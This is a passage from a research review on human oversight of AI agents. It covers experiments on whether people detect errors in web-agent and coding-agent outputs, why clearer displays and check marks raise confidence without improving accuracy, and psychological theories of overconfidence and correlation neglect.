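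Half of the participants could edit the plan, while the others had to use it as written. Half of each group then approved or corrected the agent's actions one at a time, and the rest received the results of an automatic run. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone did the same six tasks, three with a correct initial plan and three with a flawed one.

The researchers expected that people who took part would get better at judging when to trust the agent. After each stage, they asked participants whether they trusted the plan or its execution to produce a correct outcome, yes or no. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a good plan or a correct result, or distrusted a bad one. Calibrated trust here therefore means accuracy, and on tasks where the plan or result is always wrong, it means error detection.

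Taking part did not improve these judgments. Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 50 or 51 percent in all four groups. This null result is more informative than HANSEL's because the sample was larger and participants' averages varied little, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the effect of editing stays within about 4 points of zero, so any effect on average calibrated trust in these six tasks was small.

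The results for individual tasks show that the 50 percent average reflects people trusting most plans, rather than judging well on some tasks and badly on others. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 percent trusted the correct plans and 87 percent trusted the flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked plausible because they were clearly structured and covered most of the requirements.

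However, the measure is harsh on some participants. The researchers counted any plan below the top quality rating as flawed, including one for paying a credit card bill. In the fully automatic group, the agent still completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time, so someone who trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome was usually right but was counted as having miscalibrated trust.

A currency task gives a clearer test. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out one exchange, and every run failed unless someone edited the plan.

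| Currency task, participants who could not edit the plan | Automatic execution | Participant approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the flawed plan before execution | 11% | 20% |
| Distrusted the failed result after execution | 48% | 44% |
| Runs with a correct result | 0% | 0% |

People were much more likely to recognise the problem after execution than before it, but about half still trusted a result that was missing one of the two exchanges. Those who had approved each action did no better than those who had only received the result. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about −21 to +13 percentage points, so approval could have had a moderate effect in either direction.

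Taking part also lowered people's confidence. Participants who could edit plans were less confident about the planning than those in the fully automatic group, and those who approved actions were less confident about the execution. He and colleagues count this and the greater mental effort as drawbacks, but people who trust 87 percent of flawed plans have reason to be less confident. The published averages don't show whether confidence fell more for flawed plans than for correct ones.

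Editing the plans had mixed effects. It allowed some participants to fix the currency task, which then succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of cases. But participants also damaged correct plans. The success rate for setting an alarm was 75 to 82 percent when they could edit the plan, compared with 89 to 95 percent when they could not.

### Confidence in code with hidden defects

A more recent experiment measured both confidence and error detection without comparing interfaces. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

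Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Across the whole experiment, mean confidence was 4.25 when they had fixed the defect and 4.05 when they had not, so their confidence was a poor guide to which code still needed checking.

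Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they did not. These ratings were most informative when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

Counting only repairs can understate how many errors people detect. In this experiment, participants recognised four defects that they failed to fix, so they detected at least 32 of the 71, or 45 percent. The HANSEL figures may understate detection for the same reason, by an unknown amount.

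Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, while their mean confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, people's ability to find errors and their reported confidence can each rise without much change in the other.

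The choice of errors greatly affected the results. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task but only 8 percent in another. This is another reason to doubt experiments with only four wrong outputs, such as each of the two web-agent experiments.

### Greater efficiency or false confidence

The two experiments had similar overall results, although Zhang and colleagues present HANSEL as a way to make checking more efficient, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that their interface increased false confidence. In both, the new interface came with higher confidence, shorter times and a small gain in accuracy that could be due to chance.

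The readings differ partly because the researchers analysed confidence differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues separated confidence ratings by outcome, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported one average for each interface and focused on time and effort. Zhang and colleagues do raise a similar concern in their discussion, because some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right.

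There is strong evidence that HANSEL saves time, and someone who would otherwise repeat the whole task in a browser benefits from reaching the same accuracy sooner. But it saved about as much time across all trials as in the successful ones alone, so a faster check did not indicate a correct answer. It is uncertain whether saving time makes people detect fewer errors.

The warning about false confidence has weaker statistical support, but it concerns the cases where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. The HANSEL researchers already have a confidence rating for every trial, so they could test the warning without another experiment by comparing the ratings for the 28 wrong outputs that people judged with each interface. If confidence on those trials also rose by more than a point, while people corrected only two more answers, that would support the warning. If most of the rise came from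 trials where the agent was right, that would support the more favourable reading.

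## What people said and did while checking an agent

Ratings and error counts don't show how people reach their verdicts. In the first two of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encouraged people to think aloud as they worked with Magentic-UI, and interviewed them afterwards. Each of these two studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both.

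### Missed errors in live tasks

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once. They asked it to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, to save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website to a file in alphabetical order, and to answer the question about annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task.

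These figures don't measure how often people missed errors, because the researchers judged what the person and the agent produced together. A wrong result could mean that the person missed an error or noticed it but couldn't fix it. The counts also leave out errors that people caught and corrected along the way.

In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the agent's log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the wrong recipe results, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the page.

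In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent used an estimate of the youth ticket price. Three participants noticed, but they still needed the real price, and none of them got the right answer. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation, one using the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Two participants realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent did not fulfil both requests.

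Many participants were unlikely to find the estimate because of how they checked. Four concentrated on the final result instead of the trace. Four others looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong, and the saving in dollars did not. One of these four would click into the details "if I see signs of inaccuracy".

### Three shorter summaries

Nine of the twelve participants found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow, so the researchers drafted three summaries by hand for the second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed requirements and assumptions, and later became the basis of the interface in the controlled experiment. The full trace remained available with all three.

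Participants used each summary to judge three finished outputs, two wrong and one correct. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, which the controlled experiment used. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong outputs | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
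| Right verdicts on the correct output | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Mean time on wrong outputs | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Mean time on the correct output | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |
| Times people consulted the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The specification did best, but the ranking is only suggestive because each summary was tested on different tasks. One wrong output shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offers classes before 7 a.m., which people might doubt however it was displayed. Of the three summaries, people were fastest with the citation summary on wrong outputs and slowest with it on correct ones, which also suggests that the tasks mattered a great deal. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the 26-percentage-point difference between the flowchart and the specification would have a 95 percent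 interval of about −2 to +54, treating the verdicts as independent.

The percentages for wrong outputs may also include people who didn't accept the output but may not have found the error. Participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm" instead of yes or no, and the researchers counted this as right where they considered it a valid interpretation. It counted as right for both wrong outputs with the citation summary, but for only one of the two with each of the others.

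The specification may have done better partly because people worked harder with it. They consulted the full trace more often, and one participant said, "I mainly had to go check the whole trajectory myself". Across all three outputs, participants spent an average of almost nine minutes per task, while they had estimated beforehand that doing these tasks by hand would take about seven. The comparison is rough, because the recorded times include thinking aloud and writing answers, and the highest estimate people could choose was "10+" minutes. Still, if checking takes this long, using the agent may save little or no work.

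Participants ranked four displays by preference and by how well they would support validation. The full trace came last for preference, with a mean rank of 3.00, and the specification came first with 2.08. For validation, the full trace came first with 2.00, because of its detail, and the specification came second with 2.25. But only eight of the twelve participants answered the validation question. Those eight had given the full trace a mean preference rank of 2.75, slightly better than the flowchart's, so the gap between its two rankings is smaller for them. Three of the eight ranked the full trace first for validation, three the specification and two the citation summary.

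### Reasons for accepting wrong outputs

In the second study, the main reason people gave for accepting a wrong output was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Six people said this, including one who wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and another who wrote that the steps "seem logical".

Checking an agent's process can expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an output because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, as the question required. But checking the process is less useful when the agent takes a sensible step and carries it out badly, for example by opening the right page and overlooking half of it.

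A reasonable process was also a poor guide to whether a verdict was right. Five people mentioned it when they accepted a correct answer, and six mentioned it when they accepted a wrong one. There were 33 verdicts of each kind.

Four participants accepted wrong outputs because they could see supporting evidence. One wrote that the summary "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". That judgment doesn't cover criteria the participant hadn't thought of. When several screenshots supported one point, five participants did not open them all, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information.

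In the controlled experiment, participants often checked the parts of a task that were easy to verify. Nine checked things such as the arithmetic, and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but they missed errors elsewhere.

One participant in that experiment said that the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense to me", and concluded that the results were correct. Requirements that make sense describe the task well, but the participant's remark does not address whether the answer meets them.

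The researchers suspect that the green check marks raised confidence, but the one participant they quote on the marks did not know whether to trust the system's confidence, because with a check mark "it just seems like it's 100% confident". The quoted remarks therefore don't directly support the researchers' suspicion, but they don't count against it either, since the marks could affect people who never mention them.

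Only two people in the controlled experiment cited a reasonable plan when they accepted a wrong output, compared with six who cited the process in the second study. The new interface may have reduced this kind of reasoning. But people in the controlled experiment did not have to think aloud, so they may have explained themselves less.

### What a trace leaves out

A person who reads the whole trace carefully can still only check what the agent did. One participant in the controlled experiment said there was no way to check whether the search was complete, then added, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." All twelve participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. Three wondered whether it had missed more legitimate sources, and four expected to need a search engine to confirm an answer or find out whether information was missing.

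The problem is worst when the agent reports that it found nothing, as in the film task of the controlled experiment and two of the six wrong outputs in the second study. One participant preferred the specification because it at least showed what the agent had been unable to find, and said the other summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". Another complained that citations lead people down the agent's own path, so that "we cannot validate by other sources".

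An agent's assumptions can be just as hard to see. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the agent the same question about annual passes for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, and it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. For the aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim resident prices, it consistently assumed that the same family did not live there. The agent took the easiest path through each website. Each trace looks sensible on its own, and a family that compared the two savings would not know that they rested on opposite assumptions.

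When a question allowed several reasonable answers, the benchmark's answer key had the same bias toward the easiest path. For one question about shipping prices, the official answer is based on a parcel that isn't going to a home address, because selecting a home address would require ticking a box. An agent can therefore match the official answer and still be wrong for the person who asked.

### Changing standards of correctness

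Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. In the first study, several added dishes to their order after seeing the menu or asked for a different file format after seeing the result. When the restaurant's website had technical problems, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The researchers adjusted their scoring when people changed a task, since a result that was wrong for the original request could be right for the new one.

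In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals grade a language model's outputs as good or bad in order to build automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. The paper calls these changes "criteria drift". For example, two people had required every name the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most of them were. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

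Some of this is learning. People may not know that resident prices exist until the agent finds them, and a better understanding of the task should change their verdict. But people can also lower their standard to fit what the agent produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes and raises the question of how much they reflect genuine drift and how much they reflect a reaction to the particular outputs on the screen. Once its participants had seen outputs, they paid more attention to formatting and readability and less to some of their earlier concerns.

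People can become more confident in a verdict by lowering their standard, without checking anything further. The person who settled for five recipes could be very confident that the result was good enough, but that confidence would be scored as misplaced under an answer key that required all six. This problem was less likely in the controlled experiment because its questions had fixed answers, but three participants still disagreed with the assumptions listed in the new interface and would have changed them for their own use.

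### How far to trust people's explanations

People can often report what they looked at and thought about, but they are less reliable about what caused their judgement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by citing causes that seem plausible. "The process looked reasonable" is a plausible reason to accept an agent's answer, but few people would say they accepted it because the page was well laid out.

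Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend the use of such reports within limits. They argue that people who think aloud can report what they are attending to at the time, but that reports become inaccurate when researchers ask about something people never attended to, because people then have to infer an answer. Remarks that participants made while checking therefore deserve more weight than their written answers to "Why or why not?", which came after the verdict. Some people may also take that question as a request to justify their choice, and so never look for its cause. *Stranger than Fiction* raises the same possibility about how people understood the question in the stocking experiment.

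People's explanations of their choices look more accurate in more recent research. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from each person's choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices.

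That method works because each person makes many similar choices and the researchers vary the features. The Magentic-UI participants gave only eight or nine verdicts each, on very different tasks, so their explanations could not be tested in a comparable way. The second study, which produced most of the remarks about a reasonable process, did not collect confidence ratings. Its participants may have accepted wrong answers for the reasons they gave, but their remarks cannot show how confident they were or which part of the display made them confident.

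## Theories of why a clearer display makes people surer

Theories of confidence and effort suggest four ways a clearer display could make people surer. It may make a verdict feel easier to reach, give people an outline they mistake for understanding, reduce the effort of checking, or repeat the agent's claims in a form that looks like new evidence. More than one could happen at once, but each leads to predictions that an experiment could disprove.

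### Ease, coherence and the strength of evidence

The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997) that people infer how well they know something from cues, because they cannot observe it directly. His participants studied pairs of words and predicted which ones they would later remember, using cues such as how closely the two words were related and how easily an answer came to mind. Such cues are often reliable, because people tend to remember familiar things easily. They mislead when something makes an answer come easily without making it more likely to be right.

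Highlighting and links could make people surer of their verdict on an agent's work by making the verdict easier to reach, if they take that ease as a sign that they are right. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat wrote that people are also surer when the considerations that come to mind all favour the same answer. A list that shows every requirement as met gives the checker only reasons to accept the result.

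People seem to use similar cues to judge how sure others are. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants watched humans or AI systems make decisions. Participants judged both to be more confident when they answered quickly or with apparent ease. This research is about the confidence people attribute to others, so it supports Koriat's theory only by analogy.

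Griffin and Tversky (1992) argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* that people respond mainly to the strength of evidence and adjust too little for its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how well the writer is placed to know.

In one of their experiments, people had to judge which side a coin favoured, when it landed on that side 60 percent of the time. Three heads in three spins and 10 heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads, because heads lead by three in both cases. Either result gives odds of 1.5³ to 1, or a 77 percent probability, that it does. People were much surer after three heads in three spins, where the proportion of heads is more striking. For a row of green check marks, strength is the proportion of requirements marked as met, and weight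 is how reliably the marks distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

If ease raises confidence, putting the same content in a less readable layout should lower people's confidence even when their verdicts stay the same. If people neglect the weight of evidence, telling them that the marks only copy the agent's claims should lower their confidence less than is warranted. Nobody has run either test with agents, but the times and ratings reconstructed from the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues allow a rough comparison.

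The evidence that speed makes people surer is mixed. With the new interface, people spent about 30 seconds less on each incorrect output, and their confidence on those outputs rose by 0.92 points. They spent about 7 seconds more on each correct output, and their confidence on those hardly changed. Within the incorrect outputs, however, the larger drop in time came with the smaller rise in confidence. Time fell by about 41 seconds for each error people detected and 17 seconds for each error they missed, while confidence rose by 0.69 points for the detected errors and 1.18 for the missed ones. It is also unclear whether speed causes confidence, since people who already feel sure stop checking sooner.

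### An outline that feels like understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how one works, and then rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the device exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this mistaken sense of understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of stories, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it.

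The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. People who can see how the main parts fit together may assume they also know the details. They can often work out some of the mechanism while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they already have.

A summary of an agent's work could produce the same feeling. Someone who reads that the agent opened the museum's website, found the prices and calculated the saving may feel that they know how it got $195, even if they don't know which ticket prices it used. This would also explain why people in the earlier Magentic-UI studies often accepted a wrong output because the process looked reasonable.

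However, understanding how an agent reached an answer is different from knowing that the answer is right. Rozenblit and Keil measured only people's ratings of their own understanding, so applying the illusion to verdicts assumes that people who feel they understand the process also feel surer of the result. The illusion also fits a flowchart of the agent's steps better than it fits the requirements-and-assumptions interface, which mostly lists conditions on the answer.

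Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to rate their confidence, explain step by step how the agent reached its answer, and then rate their confidence again. If the illusion explains why people are surer with the new interface, their confidence should fall more with that interface than with the ordinary display. Participants in the controlled experiment wrote down their reasons after rating their confidence, but they did not give a second rating.

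### The cost of checking

Koriat's theory and the illusion of explanatory depth describe mistakes in how people judge what they know. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) instead treats overreliance as a choice. In this account, people can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. They weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

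A simple version of this choice can be written as a rule:

*Check if: chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking exposes the error × loss from accepting it > cost of checking*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80 percent of errors, and accepting a wrong answer costs 50 dollars. A check is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 dollars of someone's time. If a display lowers the cost of a check from 10 dollars to 6, checking becomes worthwhile, so more people should check and catch more errors.

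Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

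| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), but not clearly in those of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | People accepted more wrong suggestions with the path in words |
| How obvious the path made a mistake | Overreliance was 0 percent when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
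| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus |
| Payment people would give up to have an explanation | About 17 credits more in a medium maze than in an easy one, and 19 more for a highlighted path than for one in words |

The comparison between highlighting and words is the most useful one for display design because both explanations contained the same path, so highlighting made checking easier without adding information. In an exploratory analysis, the path in words was no better than a suggestion with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because people have little reason to read one that takes as much effort as doing the task.

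The zero in the table comes from an exploratory study of only 15 people. The blue path made checking easier, but it also in effect marked the system's own mistake, because the system had to detect that the path had crossed a wall in order to colour it. Designers of web agents can rarely offer this, because a system that could detect the mistake could often have avoided it.

In the final study, people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find where people valued the two options equally. People valued explanations more when they saved more work, as the cost-benefit theory predicts.

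The same theory implies that the new agent displays should have helped users detect more errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a display separates the source pages from the trace, users have to find the relevant information and connect it to the agent's actions themselves. HANSEL and the links in the requirements-and-assumptions interface do much of that work for them, but error detection did not clearly improve in either experiment.

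Both studies were too small to rule out an improvement, but there are also reasons to expect a smaller one than in the mazes. The web-agent participants knew they had to judge or correct the result, so many would have checked it with either display. People may also have used the easier display to finish sooner instead of checking more. The cost-benefit theory allows for this, because someone who thinks one check is enough has no reason to do a second just because the first was quick.

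The biggest difference is that a path through a maze can prove its answer, while a web search can't. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and one that crosses a wall is visibly invalid. With web searches, the new displays mainly made it easier to check for errors that were visible in the agent's own evidence.

A fair test of the theory would need a larger experiment, with errors that the display makes easier to find and participants who are free not to check. If making checks easier did not raise error detection under those conditions, that would be evidence against the theory. The theory also concerns whether people check, and explains little about how sure they feel afterwards. Someone who has checked more has reason to be surer, but this does not explain why confidence rose most among people who missed the error. Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin,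 a co-author of the maze research, later led the Magentic-UI experiment that found this pattern.

### Check marks that carry little information

People can also become too sure because they overestimate how good the display is as evidence. The green check marks, for example, only copied the agent's claims. If an agent usually claims success whether or not it has succeeded, a check mark is little evidence that the answer is right.

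Bayes' rule shows how much a mark should change someone's belief. To apply it, one multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the ratio of two rates, namely how often correct outputs get a check mark and how often wrong outputs do. Suppose that 98 percent of correct outputs and 90 percent of wrong outputs get one. These rates and the others in this example are invented. A person who starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, should end at:

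*0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52*

The check mark should raise the person's belief that the output is correct by only two percentage points. But if they think that just 20 percent of wrong outputs get a check mark, they will instead calculate the probability that it is correct as 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.20) = 0.83.

Several check marks can make this worse. If the person treats three marks as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9 three times, reaching about 118 to 1, or a probability of 99 percent. But if all three marks come from the same mistaken account, the second and third add no evidence beyond the first.

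| Invented example, starting from 50% | Belief after one check mark | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that 90% of wrong outputs get a mark, treats the three as one | 52% | 52% |
| Knows the 90% rate, treats the three as independent | 52% | 56% |
| Thinks the rate is 20%, treats the three as one | 83% | 83% |
| Thinks the rate is 20%, treats the three as independent | 83% | 99% |

Most of the error comes from misjudging how often wrong outputs get a check mark. Double counting raises a person's confidence from 83 percent to near certainty if they overrate the marks, but makes little difference if they know the marks are nearly worthless.

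This kind of mistake can raise confidence a lot while barely improving accuracy. Suppose a person judges many outputs, half of them wrong, and the only information they have is whether each output has a check mark. Without the marks, they can only guess, so their accuracy and confidence are both 50 percent. With the marks, they accept every marked output and reject the rest, so they are right 54 percent of the time and detect 10 percent of the errors. If they know how often right and wrong outputs get a mark, their average confidence is also 54 percent. If they think that only 20 percent of wrong outputs get a mark, when 90 percent do, their average confidence is 84 percent but their accuracy is still 54 percent.

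Whether overrating a check mark makes people miss errors depends on what else they know. Suppose someone has found a reason for doubt and puts the chance that an output is correct at 30 percent. A check mark should raise this to only 32 percent, so they should still reject the output. If they overrate the mark as before, they raise it to 68 percent and accept the output. Anyone who starts between 17 and 48 percent would likewise accept an output they should reject. If people in the controlled experiment had overrated the marks this much and nothing else had changed, they should have caught fewer errors with the new interface. The links and highlighting may have helped them catch other errors, or people may have given the marks less weight.

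If the marks themselves cause false confidence, removing them but keeping the same list of requirements should make people less sure of the wrong answers they accept.

### Correlation neglect and the MIT study

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same signal. Although participants knew how the reports were produced, many treated them as independent.

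Zewe (2026) announced research on this problem for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2026, in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. The underlying paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), builds on *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a purely theoretical paper from February 2026 by largely the same team.

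In Kong and colleagues' model, a person and an AI system each have a set of cues about a yes/no question, such as the relevant laws of physics. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap combines the two judgments as follows:

*Combined log-odds = person's log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. Suppose the person and the AI have the same cues, and both conclude that "yes" is 70 percent likely, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI's judgment adds no information, but a person who fully trusts it multiplies 7/3 by 7/3 and becomes 84 percent sure. Their verdict stays the same, as would any other under these conditions, so their confidence rises without any change in accuracy.

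With partial overlap, double counting can also reduce accuracy, but the loss may be small. For example, if a person is right 76 percent of the time alone, the overlap is 0.9 and the person fully trusts the AI system, the model's formula implies that the most harmful system would reduce the person's accuracy to about 75 percent. That system is a weak one, and its few new cues do not make up for the double counting.

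Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data from ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone, stated their confidence and then saw an AI system's response. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, whose accuracy rose from 61 percent to 82 percent with AI help. The overlap was small, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers ruled out that people neglected it completely, but could not determine how much they partly neglected it. People's larger error was giving the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

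Infobae (2026) quotes Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, comparing the effect to an echo chamber, and reports that adjusting trust raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points in a test. But that figure applies only to GPT-4o and comes from a simulation in which Kong and colleagues replaced people's final choices with those of a statistical rule. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the people had. The researchers suggest this is because people could read the system's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

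The overlap between a trace and its summary is a different matter. A person and an AI system can each know something the other does not, and how much they share depends on the person, the system and the subject. A summary made only from a trace cannot contain any evidence that the trace lacks. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of a signal as the extra reduction in expected loss that it makes possible when someone already has other information. For a trace and a summary made from it, this is:

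*Value of the summary given the trace = value of both together − value of the trace = 0*

This assumes that the person has taken in the whole trace. Few people do, so they can still learn something from a summary. In that case the summary helps by saving them effort, as in the cost-benefit theory, rather than by confirming what they read in the trace. The requirements-and-assumptions interface also did more than summarize, because the researchers wrote the list of requirements by hand. A well-chosen requirement can prompt someone to check a condition they had forgotten, even if the check mark next to it is worthless.

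Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, but rewriting a summary of a trace cannot do this. The new evidence has to come from outside the agent's run, for example from a second search or a separate calculation. Kong and colleagues also assume that the AI's message conveys the same information in any format, so their model cannot explain why one display of a trace would make people surer than another.

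### What the existing data can separate

In the controlled experiment, people's confidence in correct outputs did not rise. This counts against the idea that a more readable layout simply makes people surer of everything. It also counts against the idea that people simply overrate check marks, since correct outputs would normally have them too. However, the experiment could have missed a modest rise in confidence.

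Pure double counting also fits poorly with the controlled experiment, where people's confidence no longer distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones with the new interface. A person who counts every piece of evidence twice becomes surer of each verdict, but the order of their verdicts from least to most sure does not change, so their confidence would still distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones as well as before.

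People who detected an error were also surer with the new interface. A check mark is meant to show that the answer is right, so someone who believes it should feel less sure about rejecting the answer. Easier checking explains this result better than trust in the marks does, because the person can quickly find the passage that contradicts the agent. Still, some people with slight doubts may have trusted the marks and accepted the output, so those who rejected it would be more confident on average.

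People also became much surer with HANSEL, which has no check marks, so check marks are not necessary for a large rise in confidence. An easier display to follow, less effort spent checking, and the sight of the source itself could each explain that rise, and we can't tell them apart from the published average.

Simply having an AI's answer can also make people surer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and his co-authors, not yet peer reviewed, that used film questions their AI model almost always got wrong. Access to the model's advice reduced correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 6 percent of the questions with the advice, compared with 36 percent without it. The researchers suggest that people needed less certainty before answering when they had the advice. This could explain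 a difference between two displays that both show the agent's answer only if a clearer display further reduces the certainty people need. The experiments also show that people sometimes give AI advice far too much weight, whereas the people in ChatBench gave it too little.

The maze studies come closest to isolating a single cause. The highlighted path and the path described in words contained the same information, so the difference in overreliance must come from how people read and used it. But the researchers didn't analyse people's confidence in each answer, so we don't know whether those who still missed an error had become surer. No experiment with agents separates the feeling of ease from the feeling of understanding, because a clearer outline would probably increase both.

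An experiment could separate more of these causes by varying the layout and the check marks independently. One group would see the agent's claims as plain text, and another would see them neatly arranged. Two more groups would see the same layouts with check marks that repeat the agent's claims. If the neat layout alone made people surer of wrong answers, ease or the illusion of understanding would be the likelier cause. Asking people to explain the agent's steps and then rate their confidence again would help distinguish those two. If confidence rose only with the check marks, it would be likelier that people overrate the agent's own account.

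## Experiments on explanations and source passages for single answers

Research on how people judge single machine answers is much older than research on how people check agents. The experiments asked people whether a review was positive, where a study took place or whether a solution was right, often with far more participants than in the web-agent experiments. In several of them, an explanation or highlighting made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. There is less evidence that these aids made people surer of their verdicts.

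### Explanations and the acceptance of advice

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice than when they worked alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the system in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the system 87 percent, and people with the system's help 75 percent. People who are right only about half the time will improve by accepting more advice from such a system, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

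For yes/no verdicts, a simple formula shows why. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, then:

*Change in accuracy = a × change in acceptance of right answers − (1 − a) × change in acceptance of wrong answers*

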